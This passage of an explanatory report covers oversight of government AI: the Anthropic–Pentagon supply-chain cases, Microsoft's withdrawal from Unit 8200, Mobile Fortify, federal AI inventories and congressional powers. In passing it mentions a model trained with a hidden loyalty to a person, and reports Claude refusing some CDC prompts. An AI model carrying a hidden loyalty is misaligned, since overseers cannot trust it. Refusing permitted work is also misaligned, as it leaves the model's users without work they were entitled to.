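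The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the FASCSA designation on 25 September, ruling 2–1. The majority held that this law requires no hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It thought Anthropic's training of Claude could hamper operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and thought the law did require malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

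Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will agree, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion from military supply stands, while Lin's injunction, which is now permanent, blocks the wider ban.

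### Should a supplier be able to forbid lawful uses?

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) sets out the position of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations, because elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters for how a country fights. If Congress has permitted an activity, a supplier that forbids it is overruling Congress as well as the Pentagon. People who like Anthropic's two limits might feel differently about a supplier that refused to help defend an ally because its owner disliked that country.

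The government also worried that a model might refuse to work while lives depended on it. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit relied on Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Huamani reports that Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are too vast and opaque for the government to inspect as it would inspect hardware, which, if true, means it has to trust whoever trained them.

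Officials said the limits were unnecessary in any case. In February, Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman quoted by the local radio station WFMD, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

Anthropic replied that it based its limits on what it knew about the model. It did not consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, so "lawful" offered less protection than it seemed to. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin's findings support much of this. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Nobody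 disputed that Amodei had told officials he had no objection to the operation in question.

The government is right that a supplier should not be able to switch off a lawful operation midway, but the evidence in the California case indicates that Anthropic couldn't. A refusal written into the contract is much less dangerous, because the department can read it in advance and buy from someone else. Michael has since said, in CNBC remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader refusal than the two prohibitions that Lin found in dispute.

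The contract's wording also affects whether anyone could recognise misuse. If it bans mass surveillance of Americans, an engineer can compare that ban with what she hears from users. If it allows "all lawful uses", she would have to know how government lawyers interpret the law, and that interpretation may be secret, as it was for the NSA's collection of call records.

### Terms the public has seen, and terms it has not

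The lawsuits made public the emails, the department's memorandum and much about the terms each side wanted, but they produced no proof of misuse. Neither court found that anyone had used Claude for mass spying on Americans or to kill without human control, and Anthropic's case did not depend on such a finding. The department's demand for wider permission is weak evidence of what it planned to do, because buyers often ask for more than they need.

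The record shows more about what happens when a supplier asks questions. An Anthropic executive had commented to another of the department's software vendors about the use of Claude in an operation. The record does not show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical. Michael's memorandum, as Lin quotes it, still listed Anthropic's questioning of a military use as one reason to regard the company as hostile. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to ask such questions.

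In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. MeriTalk reports that the networks operate at Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted classified data. The department disclosed almost nothing about the agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use". By July neither the department nor the companies had published the contracts, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to the department and the companies for details.

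The public therefore cannot tell whether any of the eight kept a prohibition like Anthropic's, whether their staff can see how the military uses the models, or what a company may do if it suspects a breach. Having eight suppliers weakens each one's bargaining position, because the department can move work away from an uncooperative company. It also means engineers at more firms know something about the systems.

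### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In a rare case of a large supplier withdrawing services from a state's intelligence agency, Microsoft did so from Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic eavesdropping agency. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, with *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft files and on sources in both Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The files suggested that by July 2025 about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

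Microsoft had already looked into its work for the Israeli military, and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its technology was used to target or harm people in Gaza. It conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government ran on other companies' clouds.

After the August articles, Microsoft ordered a second review and brought in the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including that the Israeli defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft disabled services for a unit in the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

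The reviewers did not open the stored files. Smith said that Microsoft had promised to protect its customers' content, so the review used only the company's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. Microsoft could confirm from these records that the ministry was using the storage, but it could not listen to the recordings to check whose voices were on them. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its promise to customers.

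The withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance. The *Guardian*'s sources said Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first articles and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft was also applying its own ban on mass surveillance of civilians. A customer can break a supplier's terms without breaking its own country's law, so Microsoft's decision did not establish that the unit had exceeded its legal authority.

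### How much of a check suppliers can be

Anthropic used its influence to try to restrain the government, which Patel had doubted AI companies would do. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. It was able to resist because most of its customers are outside the military. When it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November, its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price. A firm that depends on defence contracts would find it much harder to refuse. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic, in asking for a rehearing, argued that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The ruling gives other suppliers good reason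 to fear such punishment.

Suppliers can do most to expose misuse before a system goes into service. An official who wants a model without certain safeguards, or one trained to favour a particular person, may need help from the supplier's engineers, who can refuse or report the official. This protection fails if the government can train the model itself or download one whose internal parameters are public, or if the supplier's own executives have put a hidden loyalty in the model.

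Once the model is running, suppliers are poor at catching an authorised user with a bad motive. Suppliers that have logs seldom know what the user was allowed to do, and those whose models run on classified networks may have no logs to read. They can still preserve records, confirm a journalist's account or withdraw a service after somebody else has found the problem. Microsoft had the accounts and the staff messages, but acted on them only after two reviews and a newspaper investigation.

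## What can journalists and the public find out?

Journalists have no right to enter a ministry or read its logs, but they can publish without permission from anyone in the chain of command. Publicity often makes others act, as Microsoft did after the articles about Unit 8200. Before they can publish, journalists need some evidence of the misuse that officials do not control.

### Where reporters find evidence

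Leaked documents are usually the fastest source, and often the only one for a system the government has not announced. They contain officials' own descriptions of their work, so they are hard to deny once a reporter has checked that they are genuine. But a source can only hand over what he has. In the invented ministry, a leaked user manual would show that analysts can search travel and phone records together, but a reporter would need the usage log or a coworker who saw the analyst's screen to learn that an analyst had searched for the minister's critics.

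Many governments publish their contracts, so a reporter can look for AI purchases without inside help. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) mentions a $3.8 million contract that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave to Clearview, a face-recognition company. Notices of planned purchases can appear before anyone uses the product. In August 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, announced plans to buy an iris-scanning app from a single supplier without competition, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes in US immigration policy. A contract proves that an agency bought something but seldom reveals how the agency uses it. Contract searches also miss classified purchases and systems that one agency borrows from another.

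Freedom of information laws let people ask for government records, usually without giving a reason. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), an agency nominally has 20 working days to answer, but it can take years. The agency may withhold classified material and details of police techniques, and it sometimes refuses to confirm or deny that a record exists. A requester also has to describe the record well enough for staff to find it, which is difficult if she has never heard of the system. Requests therefore tend to work better once a leak or a contract has revealed the system's name. FOIA cannot be used to get logs that were never kept, and it does not cover the president's closest advisers.

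Journalists who persist with their requests can sometimes obtain the AI itself. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, asked European authorities for the software they used to predict welfare fraud. Rotterdam shared its code and later, facing possible court action, the machine-learning model. Reporters could then change one detail of a fictional claimant at a time and see how the risk score changed. In 2023 they reported with *WIRED* that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could all raise the score. This was evidence of bias, not misuse, and the city had already stopped using the model. But a similar experiment could help show whether someone had built a model to treat a minister's opponents more harshly.

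People affected by a system can describe what happened to them at a particular time and place. The tracking project cites interviews by NPR, the American public radio network, about agents who addressed observers of immigration enforcement by name. The agents may have got the names from face scans, but they could also have looked up car number plates. Such accounts are stronger evidence when many people independently describe the same thing or when a reporter can match them to a record. They don't cover people who never learn that a system was involved.

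### What a phone can prove

The 2021 Pegasus investigations show how much reporters can prove by examining devices. Pegasus is spyware, not AI. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells it to governments, which can use it to read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone and camera.

Forbidden Stories, a non-profit newsroom in Paris, and Amnesty International obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. They believed that NSO's customers had selected these numbers as people of interest. They shared the list with other news organisations, which began publishing on 18 July 2021. A number on a list says nothing about whether anyone hacked the phone, so reporters had to identify the owners and persuade some of them to hand over their phones. The examination worked roughly as follows:

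1. Amnesty's technical team, the Security Lab, copied data from the phone, often from a backup.
2. It searched the copy for traces it had linked to Pegasus in earlier cases, such as web addresses used to deliver the spyware and the names of programs that the spyware ran. An iPhone can keep a record that a program used the network even after the program has gone.
3. It put the traces in order of time. A visit to a known Pegasus address followed moments later by an unfamiliar program is much stronger evidence than either alone.
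4. It compared these times with those on the leaked list. On some phones the first traces appeared within seconds of the time listed for that number.

The Security Lab examined 67 phones and found signs of successful infection on 23 and of attempted infection on another 14. Tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. Android phones kept fewer of the records useful for detecting infection than iPhones did, so a clean result on an Android phone was only weak evidence that it hadn't been infected. Amnesty published its method and software, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, independently reviewed the method and judged it sound.

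NSO denied that the list showed its customers' targets and said it sold Pegasus only to fight terrorism and serious crime. Examining the phones could show that Pegasus had been on them, but not which government had sent it or whether a judge had approved. Reporters inferred who the customers were largely from the patterns of numbers on the list. In Hungary, a senior member of the ruling party confirmed in November 2021 that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus. Two months later the country's data protection authority concluded that the uses it had examined were lawful. Poland held a fuller inquiry only after a change of government.

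This method has limited value against misuse of AI. Pegasus had to run on the victim's phone, but when an official searches a database for a face or asks a model to rank tax files, the work happens on a government server and the victim has no device to examine. Investigators may learn more from the official's device. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of an app that police in Xinjiang, in western China, used with a mass surveillance platform. It had obtained a copy of the app and taken it apart with help from a German security firm. The code showed 36 types of people whom officers were told to watch, and using too much electricity was among the behaviours that could attract attention. Researchers could therefore read the state's instructions to its police without its cooperation, though they could not see everything that happened on its servers.

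### The case of Mobile Fortify

The public learned about Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app used by US immigration agents, through almost every method except device forensics. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that guards the border. CBP's systems compare it with government records and send back possible matches, with names and other details.

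On 26 June 2025, the technology news site 404 Media published the first report, *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, which relied on leaked emails. One of the emails had gone to every employee in the section of ICE that deports people. A message with so many recipients is likely to leak, and the leaker is hard to identify. The emails showed that agents inside the country were using a system that normally photographs travellers as they enter or leave. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which used leaked user manuals, showed that the results an officer sees after a scan could include a person's nationality and whether an immigration judge had decided that the person should be deported.

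On 11 September, nine Democratic senators wrote to Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, urging him to stop using the app and asking how ICE used it and what rules applied. The letter put their questions on record but could not compel ICE to answer.

Through a FOIA request, 404 Media obtained a privacy threshold analysis, a form that DHS staff fill in to decide whether a new system needs a fuller privacy review. According to the tracking project, ICE stated in the form that it does not give people the chance to decline a scan. The department keeps photographs and fingerprints for 15 years even if they match nobody, and officers may scan people of any citizenship. The project dates the form to February 2025, more than three months before the app went into use, so officials had approved these rules in writing well before the public heard of them.

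Members of the public also supplied evidence. Joseph Cox, a 404 Media reporter, described videos on social media in which officers scanned people's faces. At the end of October, CBP confirmed that its agents were using the app. DHS, its parent department, said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". On 25 November, five months after the first leak, a group of civil society organisations could still say only that ICE was "reportedly" using the app, in a letter to the department's chief privacy officer published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025).

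DHS published the first detailed official disclosure about ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, on 28 January 2026 in its yearly list of AI uses. The entry lists 20 May 2025 as the start date and the Japanese company NEC as the supplier of the technology. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* called this the first official confirmation of NEC's role. A search of ICE's contracts would probably not have revealed that role, because ICE uses the technology through CBP and has no contract with NEC for the app.

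On 3 February, Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported from federal records that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. That is six times the 200 million in the leaked manuals, but the figures may measure different things. The manuals gave the number of images that a scan was run against, while Bloomberg gave the total in the databases behind the app. Neither figure is a number of people, since the government may hold many pictures of one person. On 5 February, *WIRED* reported that ICE had used the app 100,000 times in the field.

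In June 2026 Biometric Update reported on another privacy form. The form described an app, probably the same one, that ICE had made available since September 2025 to local police helping with immigration enforcement. More than 1,000 local agencies could eventually receive it.

### What the evidence establishes

ICE says the app is meant to confirm people's identities in the field when officers have limited information and would otherwise have to search several systems. It also mentions investigations and the protection of victims. Official documents confirm that ICE uses the app inside the country, offers no way to refuse a scan, and put the app into service before completing the safeguards it is asked to report on in the inventory. In January 2026, eight months after the launch, ICE listed testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training and an appeal process as still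 in progress.

Journalists have also found evidence of errors. Hendrix writes that 404 Media found a case in which the app misidentified a woman twice during a raid, although ICE had described its results as "definitive". The account comes from testimony obtained by Cox, in which a CBP official said the app returned two different names for the woman in Oregon. This casts doubt on the app's accuracy but does not prove misuse. It would be hard to excuse an agency that kept calling the results definitive after learning of such errors.

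The claim that ICE exceeds its authority is unproven. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told 404 Media that Congress had never authorised DHS to use face recognition in this way. This is a serious legal argument, and it resembles the earlier hypothetical case of a border agency using its cameras on demonstrations. But the leaks and the inventory do not establish what the law allows. Scanning an American citizen does not break the app's internal rules either, since the privacy form permits it. Bloomberg reported that agents had used the databases while detaining American protesters. Showing that agents chose people because of their politics would require comparing the scans with the recorded reasons for them, and the public has no access to those records.

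### What US agencies must publish

*AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency* (Langevin, 2025) traces the requirement for the yearly list that named NEC to a 2020 executive order by Donald Trump, which Congress later wrote into law. The paper gives the example of a veteran whose benefit payment stops after he changes his bank details. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to catch fraudulent changes of that kind, and the public knows this because the department listed the system.

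The current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Russell Vought issued it on 3 April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House. The memorandum requires agencies to list their AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version. It exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from this inventory. It also excludes most basic and applied research, and AI that is part of a national security system anywhere in government.

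Agencies have further duties for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. They must test it before use, assess its likely effects and have someone who did not develop it review that assessment. They must then monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these standards or stop using the AI, so Mobile Fortify's unfinished safeguards did not violate the memorandum in January. Limited pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after explaining in writing why meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and the agency must publish a summary.

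OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies withhold an entry from their public AI inventories if releasing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, for example if it is exempt under FOIA. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. They may not withhold an entry to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. This is a good rule, but the officials who apply it may be the ones with something to conceal. The guidance also creates no rights for the public, so someone who suspects an omission cannot rely on it alone to force a correction.

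### The Homeland Security inventory

Press accounts of the January 2026 inventory give different totals, mainly because some count every entry and others only active uses.

| Category | All entries, as counted by Hendrix | Active uses, as counted by FedScoop |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 55 | 51 |
| Not high-impact | 134 | 108 |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not to be | 49 | 46 |
| Total | 238 | 205 |

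The active counts come from FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), which leaves out 33 entries that are presumably retired systems. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* reproduces OMB's combined government-wide file, which has the same 238 entries for DHS, 55 of them high-impact.

FedScoop found that active uses had grown by nearly 37 per cent since July 2025, which implies there were about 150 then. ICE accounted for much of the increase. Its total nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, reaching 51, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). A longer list can also result from better reporting. NASA's inventory grew from 18 uses to 425 in a year, mostly because the agency began including research projects, its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

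Growth figures also depend on the baseline. That FedScoop article puts the growth across government at nearly 70 per cent, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105 per cent. Both count about 3,600 uses in 2025, but Government Executive compares this with 1,757 in 2024, whereas FedScoop's percentage implies an earlier total of about 2,100. Anyone who cites the growth of government AI from these files should say which edition they used as the baseline.

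Hendrix reports that the risk management fields are more than 80 per cent empty across all DHS records. Most of these blanks are allowed, because OMB requires those answers only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed, and 183 of the 238 entries (77 per cent) are not high-impact.

AI Analytics counts 445 high-impact uses of AI across the government. For any given safeguard, about 71 per cent of them have no answer, and agencies report an established appeal process for only 16. Some of these blanks must be legitimate, because the 445 include systems that agencies are still developing or testing. A blank can mean that the agency did no work, did the work but failed to report it, or had no duty to answer. The public cannot tell which without checking the system's stage of development, and even that is often not enough.

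DHS presumed that 49 of its uses were high-impact and then decided they were not. These deserve more attention than the blanks. DHS has under 7 per cent of the government's listed uses but nearly half of the 110 that were reclassified in this way. This partly reflects its work, since the memorandum presumes that many uses in policing and immigration are high-impact. But reclassifying a system also frees the agency from the safeguards required for high-impact uses.

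One of the 49 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps ICE find people to arrest. DHS says the tool's output is limited to standardised addresses and is not a principal basis for significant decisions. According to Hendrix, a user guide obtained by 404 Media describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a file on each person and a score for how reliable the address is. A tool that helps decide which neighbourhoods agents raid seems to have a significant effect on residents, even if, as DHS could argue, an officer still makes the final decision. Just Security criticised DHS's 2024 inventory, which predates the current rules, for treating some systems as harmless to rights because a person reviewed the output, although people tend to defer to machines.

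### Changes between editions

In July 2026, three months after OMB's deadline, DHS posted a revised inventory. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing information on safeguards for high-impact uses. The department may have completed the safeguards on time and only reported them late. If it completed them late, and no waiver or exemption applied, it should have stopped using the systems in the meantime.

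Some entries became less informative. CBP stopped classifying an identity app for travellers as high-impact, gave no reason in the inventory and deleted the safeguards it had previously reported from the entry. ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to the pilot stage, although DHS had said it became operational in September 2025, and removed its safeguard answers. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum standards. Other revisions made the record more accurate. ICE now listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed, with a start date of June 2025, about a year before the inventory showed that it was in use.

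Outsiders noticed these changes because they could compare the new file with January's. Hendrix's publication, Tech Policy Press, had built a search tool for the inventory and kept copies of the spreadsheets. Saving each edition takes almost no effort and preserves evidence of any entry that an agency later deletes. It does not reveal systems that an agency never listed.

### Registers in Britain and the European Union

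Britain asks public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly. The government made these records compulsory for central departments in February 2024. That November the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since the change, and in January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records. Departments can withhold information for reasons such as national security, and police forces outside central government can publish records but don't have to.

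Information requests have filled part of the gap in public records. In 2024, after about a year of trying, the campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about a Home Office tool that recommends action in immigration cases. The documents showed that officials could accept a recommendation with a click but had to write an explanation to reject one. This detail is a good indication of how much independent judgement officials are likely to exercise, but a short public record might easily leave it out.

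The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems. Companies that supply these systems and public authorities that use them will have to register. The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

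An app like Mobile Fortify would probably fall into that closed section. European regulators would know about it, but a journalist could not look up its supplier or start date, as anyone can in the American file. The American public therefore gets more information about police and immigration AI, at least in principle. The European approach lets agencies tell a regulator about sensitive systems without also informing the people under investigation. But it depends heavily on the regulator being willing to challenge a police force or ministry when the public does not know there is a system to ask about.

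### What a register cannot show

An inventory contains only what an agency chooses to disclose. DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) says the department's list covers "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, and officials decide what is sensitive. Those decisions can change with policy. In early 2024 the department's AI board told staff to disclose as many uses as possible, and staff reconsidered some they had previously withheld, according to DHS (2024). The Justice Department also withheld some details about law enforcement from its 2024 list, though DOJ (2025) says it preferred releasing part of an entry to withholding all of it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report from Congress's audit office, found that DHS did not check whether it had characterised each published use correctly.

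Biometric Update points out that no single entry explains how Mobile Fortify, CBP's databases and the systems for screening travellers connect. Readers would have to piece together several entries to learn that a photograph taken in the street may end up in a database that affects someone's next trip abroad.

The national security exemption is a larger gap. If a faction planned to seize power with military or intelligence AI, neither the American inventory nor the European database would cover the systems it used. Even if the rules did cover them, the faction would be very unlikely to report what it was doing.

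Inventories are more useful against ordinary misuse. If a leak reveals a system that should be on the list and isn't, the omission is a reason to investigate. If the system is listed, witnesses can compare its stated purpose with what they have seen. For example, if the inventory says an app is for confirming identities during enforcement, an officer who has watched colleagues use it to collect the names of people at a demonstration can describe the difference to a reporter or an inspector.

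But a register entry describes a system, not the individual searches people make with it. The interior ministry could truthfully register its tool as one that searches travel and phone records in terrorism cases, and the entry would stay the same if the analyst used the tool to find the minister's critics.

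## What can a legislature demand to see?

A parliamentary committee can often make the interior ministry hand over the log of the analyst's search for the minister's critics, which a reporter cannot do. An individual legislator may have no more power than the reporter. In the US Congress, the majority party chairs the committees and controls most of the powers that can force an agency to answer, so members of the minority can usually only request information.

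### From letters to budgets

Any legislator can write to an agency or a company, but the recipient can ignore the letter without committing a crime. It is a crime, however, to lie in a committee's investigation.

Congress can also require an agency by law to report on a subject every year, or whenever a specified event occurs. The requirement stays in force whichever party is in charge. But these reports have the same weakness as AI inventories, because the agency writes them itself. Many also arrive late.

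Officials usually brief a small group of members on secret programmes behind closed doors. The members can ask follow-up questions but cannot repeat the answers in public. Sometimes an agency lets them read documents on its own computers, where it can see what they search for. In February 2026 three House Democrats told the Justice Department to stop tracking lawmakers' searches of its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender, according to ABC News' *Key House Democrats demand Bondi cease tracking Epstein files search history* (2026). In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency staff had improperly accessed a computer drive that Senate investigators were using to study CIA interrogations.

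A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. A committee can issue one by majority vote, and many committees let the chair do it alone. If an official defies the order, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute. The department normally declines when the president has claimed *executive privilege*, the right to keep some internal deliberations confidential. Congress can also sue, but that is slow. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, after the president he had served left office. In theory either chamber could arrest someone who refuses, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

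Conditions on funding can work better, because an agency needs Congress to approve its spending. In the defense policy act for 2026, Congress withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until his department supplied some overdue reports and unedited video of strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes similar pressure in the Senate's draft for the following year, including limits on officials' travel. These conditions have to become law, so either chamber can block them and the president can veto them.

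The minority can occasionally win a subpoena if a few members of the majority vote with it. House Oversight Democrats (2026) say they introduced a subcommittee motion in July 2025 to subpoena the Epstein files. It passed because three Republicans voted for it.

### Two letters from the minority

On 6 July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for the full terms of the contracts under which eight companies supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, and for any changes that either side had proposed (Warren 2026). She also asked whether his department used AI to analyse bulk data about Americans or to choose which of them to watch. In a separate letter, she asked seven of the companies for signed copies of their contracts. She did not write to OpenAI, which had released some of its contract language in February.

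Warren asked the companies, among other things, how much their security-cleared staff could see of the queries, data and outputs inside a classified system. The answer would help show whether the companies could notice misuse at all. She set a deadline of 20 July for replies to both letters. No reply from the department or the companies appears to be public.

Warren had also written to Hegseth in March, and she accused the department of a "continued refusal" to give answers. She claimed that the contracts would permit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. She inferred this from the phrase "any lawful use", and conceded that nobody could assess the safeguards without seeing the full contracts. Her letters contain no evidence that anyone had used the eight companies' models in these ways.

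The other request concerned the president. On 1 October *TIME* reported that Donald Trump had spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, during a meeting with Musk. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) recounts that he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official at the meeting said Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. US forces captured Maduro weeks later.

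Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump on 28 October. They argued that the prompts he and his staff gave chatbots, and the answers they received, were presidential records that the White House had to keep. They requested a closed briefing by 11 November. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, they wanted to know whether the White House logged and audited staff conversations with chatbots, and whether suppliers could read or keep those conversations.

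Some of the letter was more speculative. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that Raskin and Garcia cited a US strike that killed 123 children at an Iranian school and a near-miss involving a misidentified ship as examples of AI misuse. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that neither episode shows that Grok was involved, and that there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the Venezuelan operation. A president who asks a chatbot for advice is also not necessarily misusing it, since he could be careless or just curious.

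The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes a president's official records public property, but the Justice Department concluded on 1 April that the Act is unconstitutional. The White House issued its own records policy the next day. Schiff (2026) and other senators wrote that they feared staff would use the Justice Department's opinion to destroy records. A spokeswoman replied that under the new policy "important records will be preserved", according to Good Morning America. That wording leaves the White House to decide which records are important. A White House official also told *Politico* that the administration preserves all records required by law, but that may exclude records covered by the Act if the White House treats the Act as invalid. The House Democrats' Litigation Task Force has asked a court to uphold the Act.

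Raskin and Garcia learned of the Grok conversation from a magazine. Garcia had also learned from the press in July 2025, when he and Stephen Lynch, another Democrat, questioned the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies. FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government* says the outlet had already reported that the agency was testing Grok. The agency then took down a public page of computer code, and the two members asked for its full history. Legislators can use letters like these to request records that journalists don't have, but they usually learn from journalists that there is something to ask about.

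### An order to contractors

If the White House deletes its chatbot records, the company that supplies the chatbot may still have copies. Congressional committees that cannot get an answer from an agency can subpoena its contractors. Democrats will have that power in both chambers from January 2027, but the administration has already moved to restrict it.

On 20 November Trump ordered every federal contractor and subcontractor to consult the White House about requests from Congress and to withhold any communications the administration considers privileged. The order covers tens of thousands of businesses (Los Angeles Times, *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding*, 2026) and would include companies that supply AI. Those that disobey could lose their contracts. Penalties are not automatic, but agencies must consider which would be appropriate (Higham,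 *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*, 2026).

Earlier that week Will Scharf, the White House counsel, had told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. He also dismissed Garcia's requests that officials and members of Trump's family preserve documents, noting that Democrats were not yet the majority and could not compel anyone.

The White House says the order protects executive privilege and stops members of Congress from harassing private companies. Presidents of both parties have claimed the privilege, and some discussions between officials and contractors probably need to stay confidential. But the order lets officials decide which records of their own dealings Congress may see.

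But it does not cancel a subpoena. In 1976 a House subcommittee demanded letters in which the FBI had asked AT&T, the telephone company, for help with wiretaps that no judge had approved. AT&T was willing to comply, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. The federal appeals court in Washington did not rule fully for either side and pushed them to negotiate. An AI company in the same position could risk contempt of Congress if it withheld its records and lose its government business if it handed them over. It would have a strong incentive to wait for a court to decide, and the delay would help anyone trying to hide misuse.

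### What the Church Committee found

The Senate once gave a committee the authority that Warren lacks, and the staff to use it. In January 1975, after newspapers reported CIA spying inside the United States, senators voted 82–4 to investigate the intelligence agencies. Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, chaired the committee, which had six Democrats and five Republicans. Its staff, who numbered about 150 at their peak, read internal files and questioned hundreds of witnesses.

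Some of the programmes they examined closely resemble the analyst's search, though none involved AI. For 30 years, telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of telegrams entering or leaving the United States. By the early 1970s, NSA analysts were reading about 150,000 messages a month. Between 1967 and 1973, the agency also searched its intercepts for the names of about 1,200 Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War.

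The committee also found selective enforcement. A special unit of the tax service had opened files on about 11,000 people and organisations, and had picked many of them for their politics rather than on evidence that they owed tax. Investigators could see the pattern once they had the unit's lists and the memoranda explaining why the unit existed.

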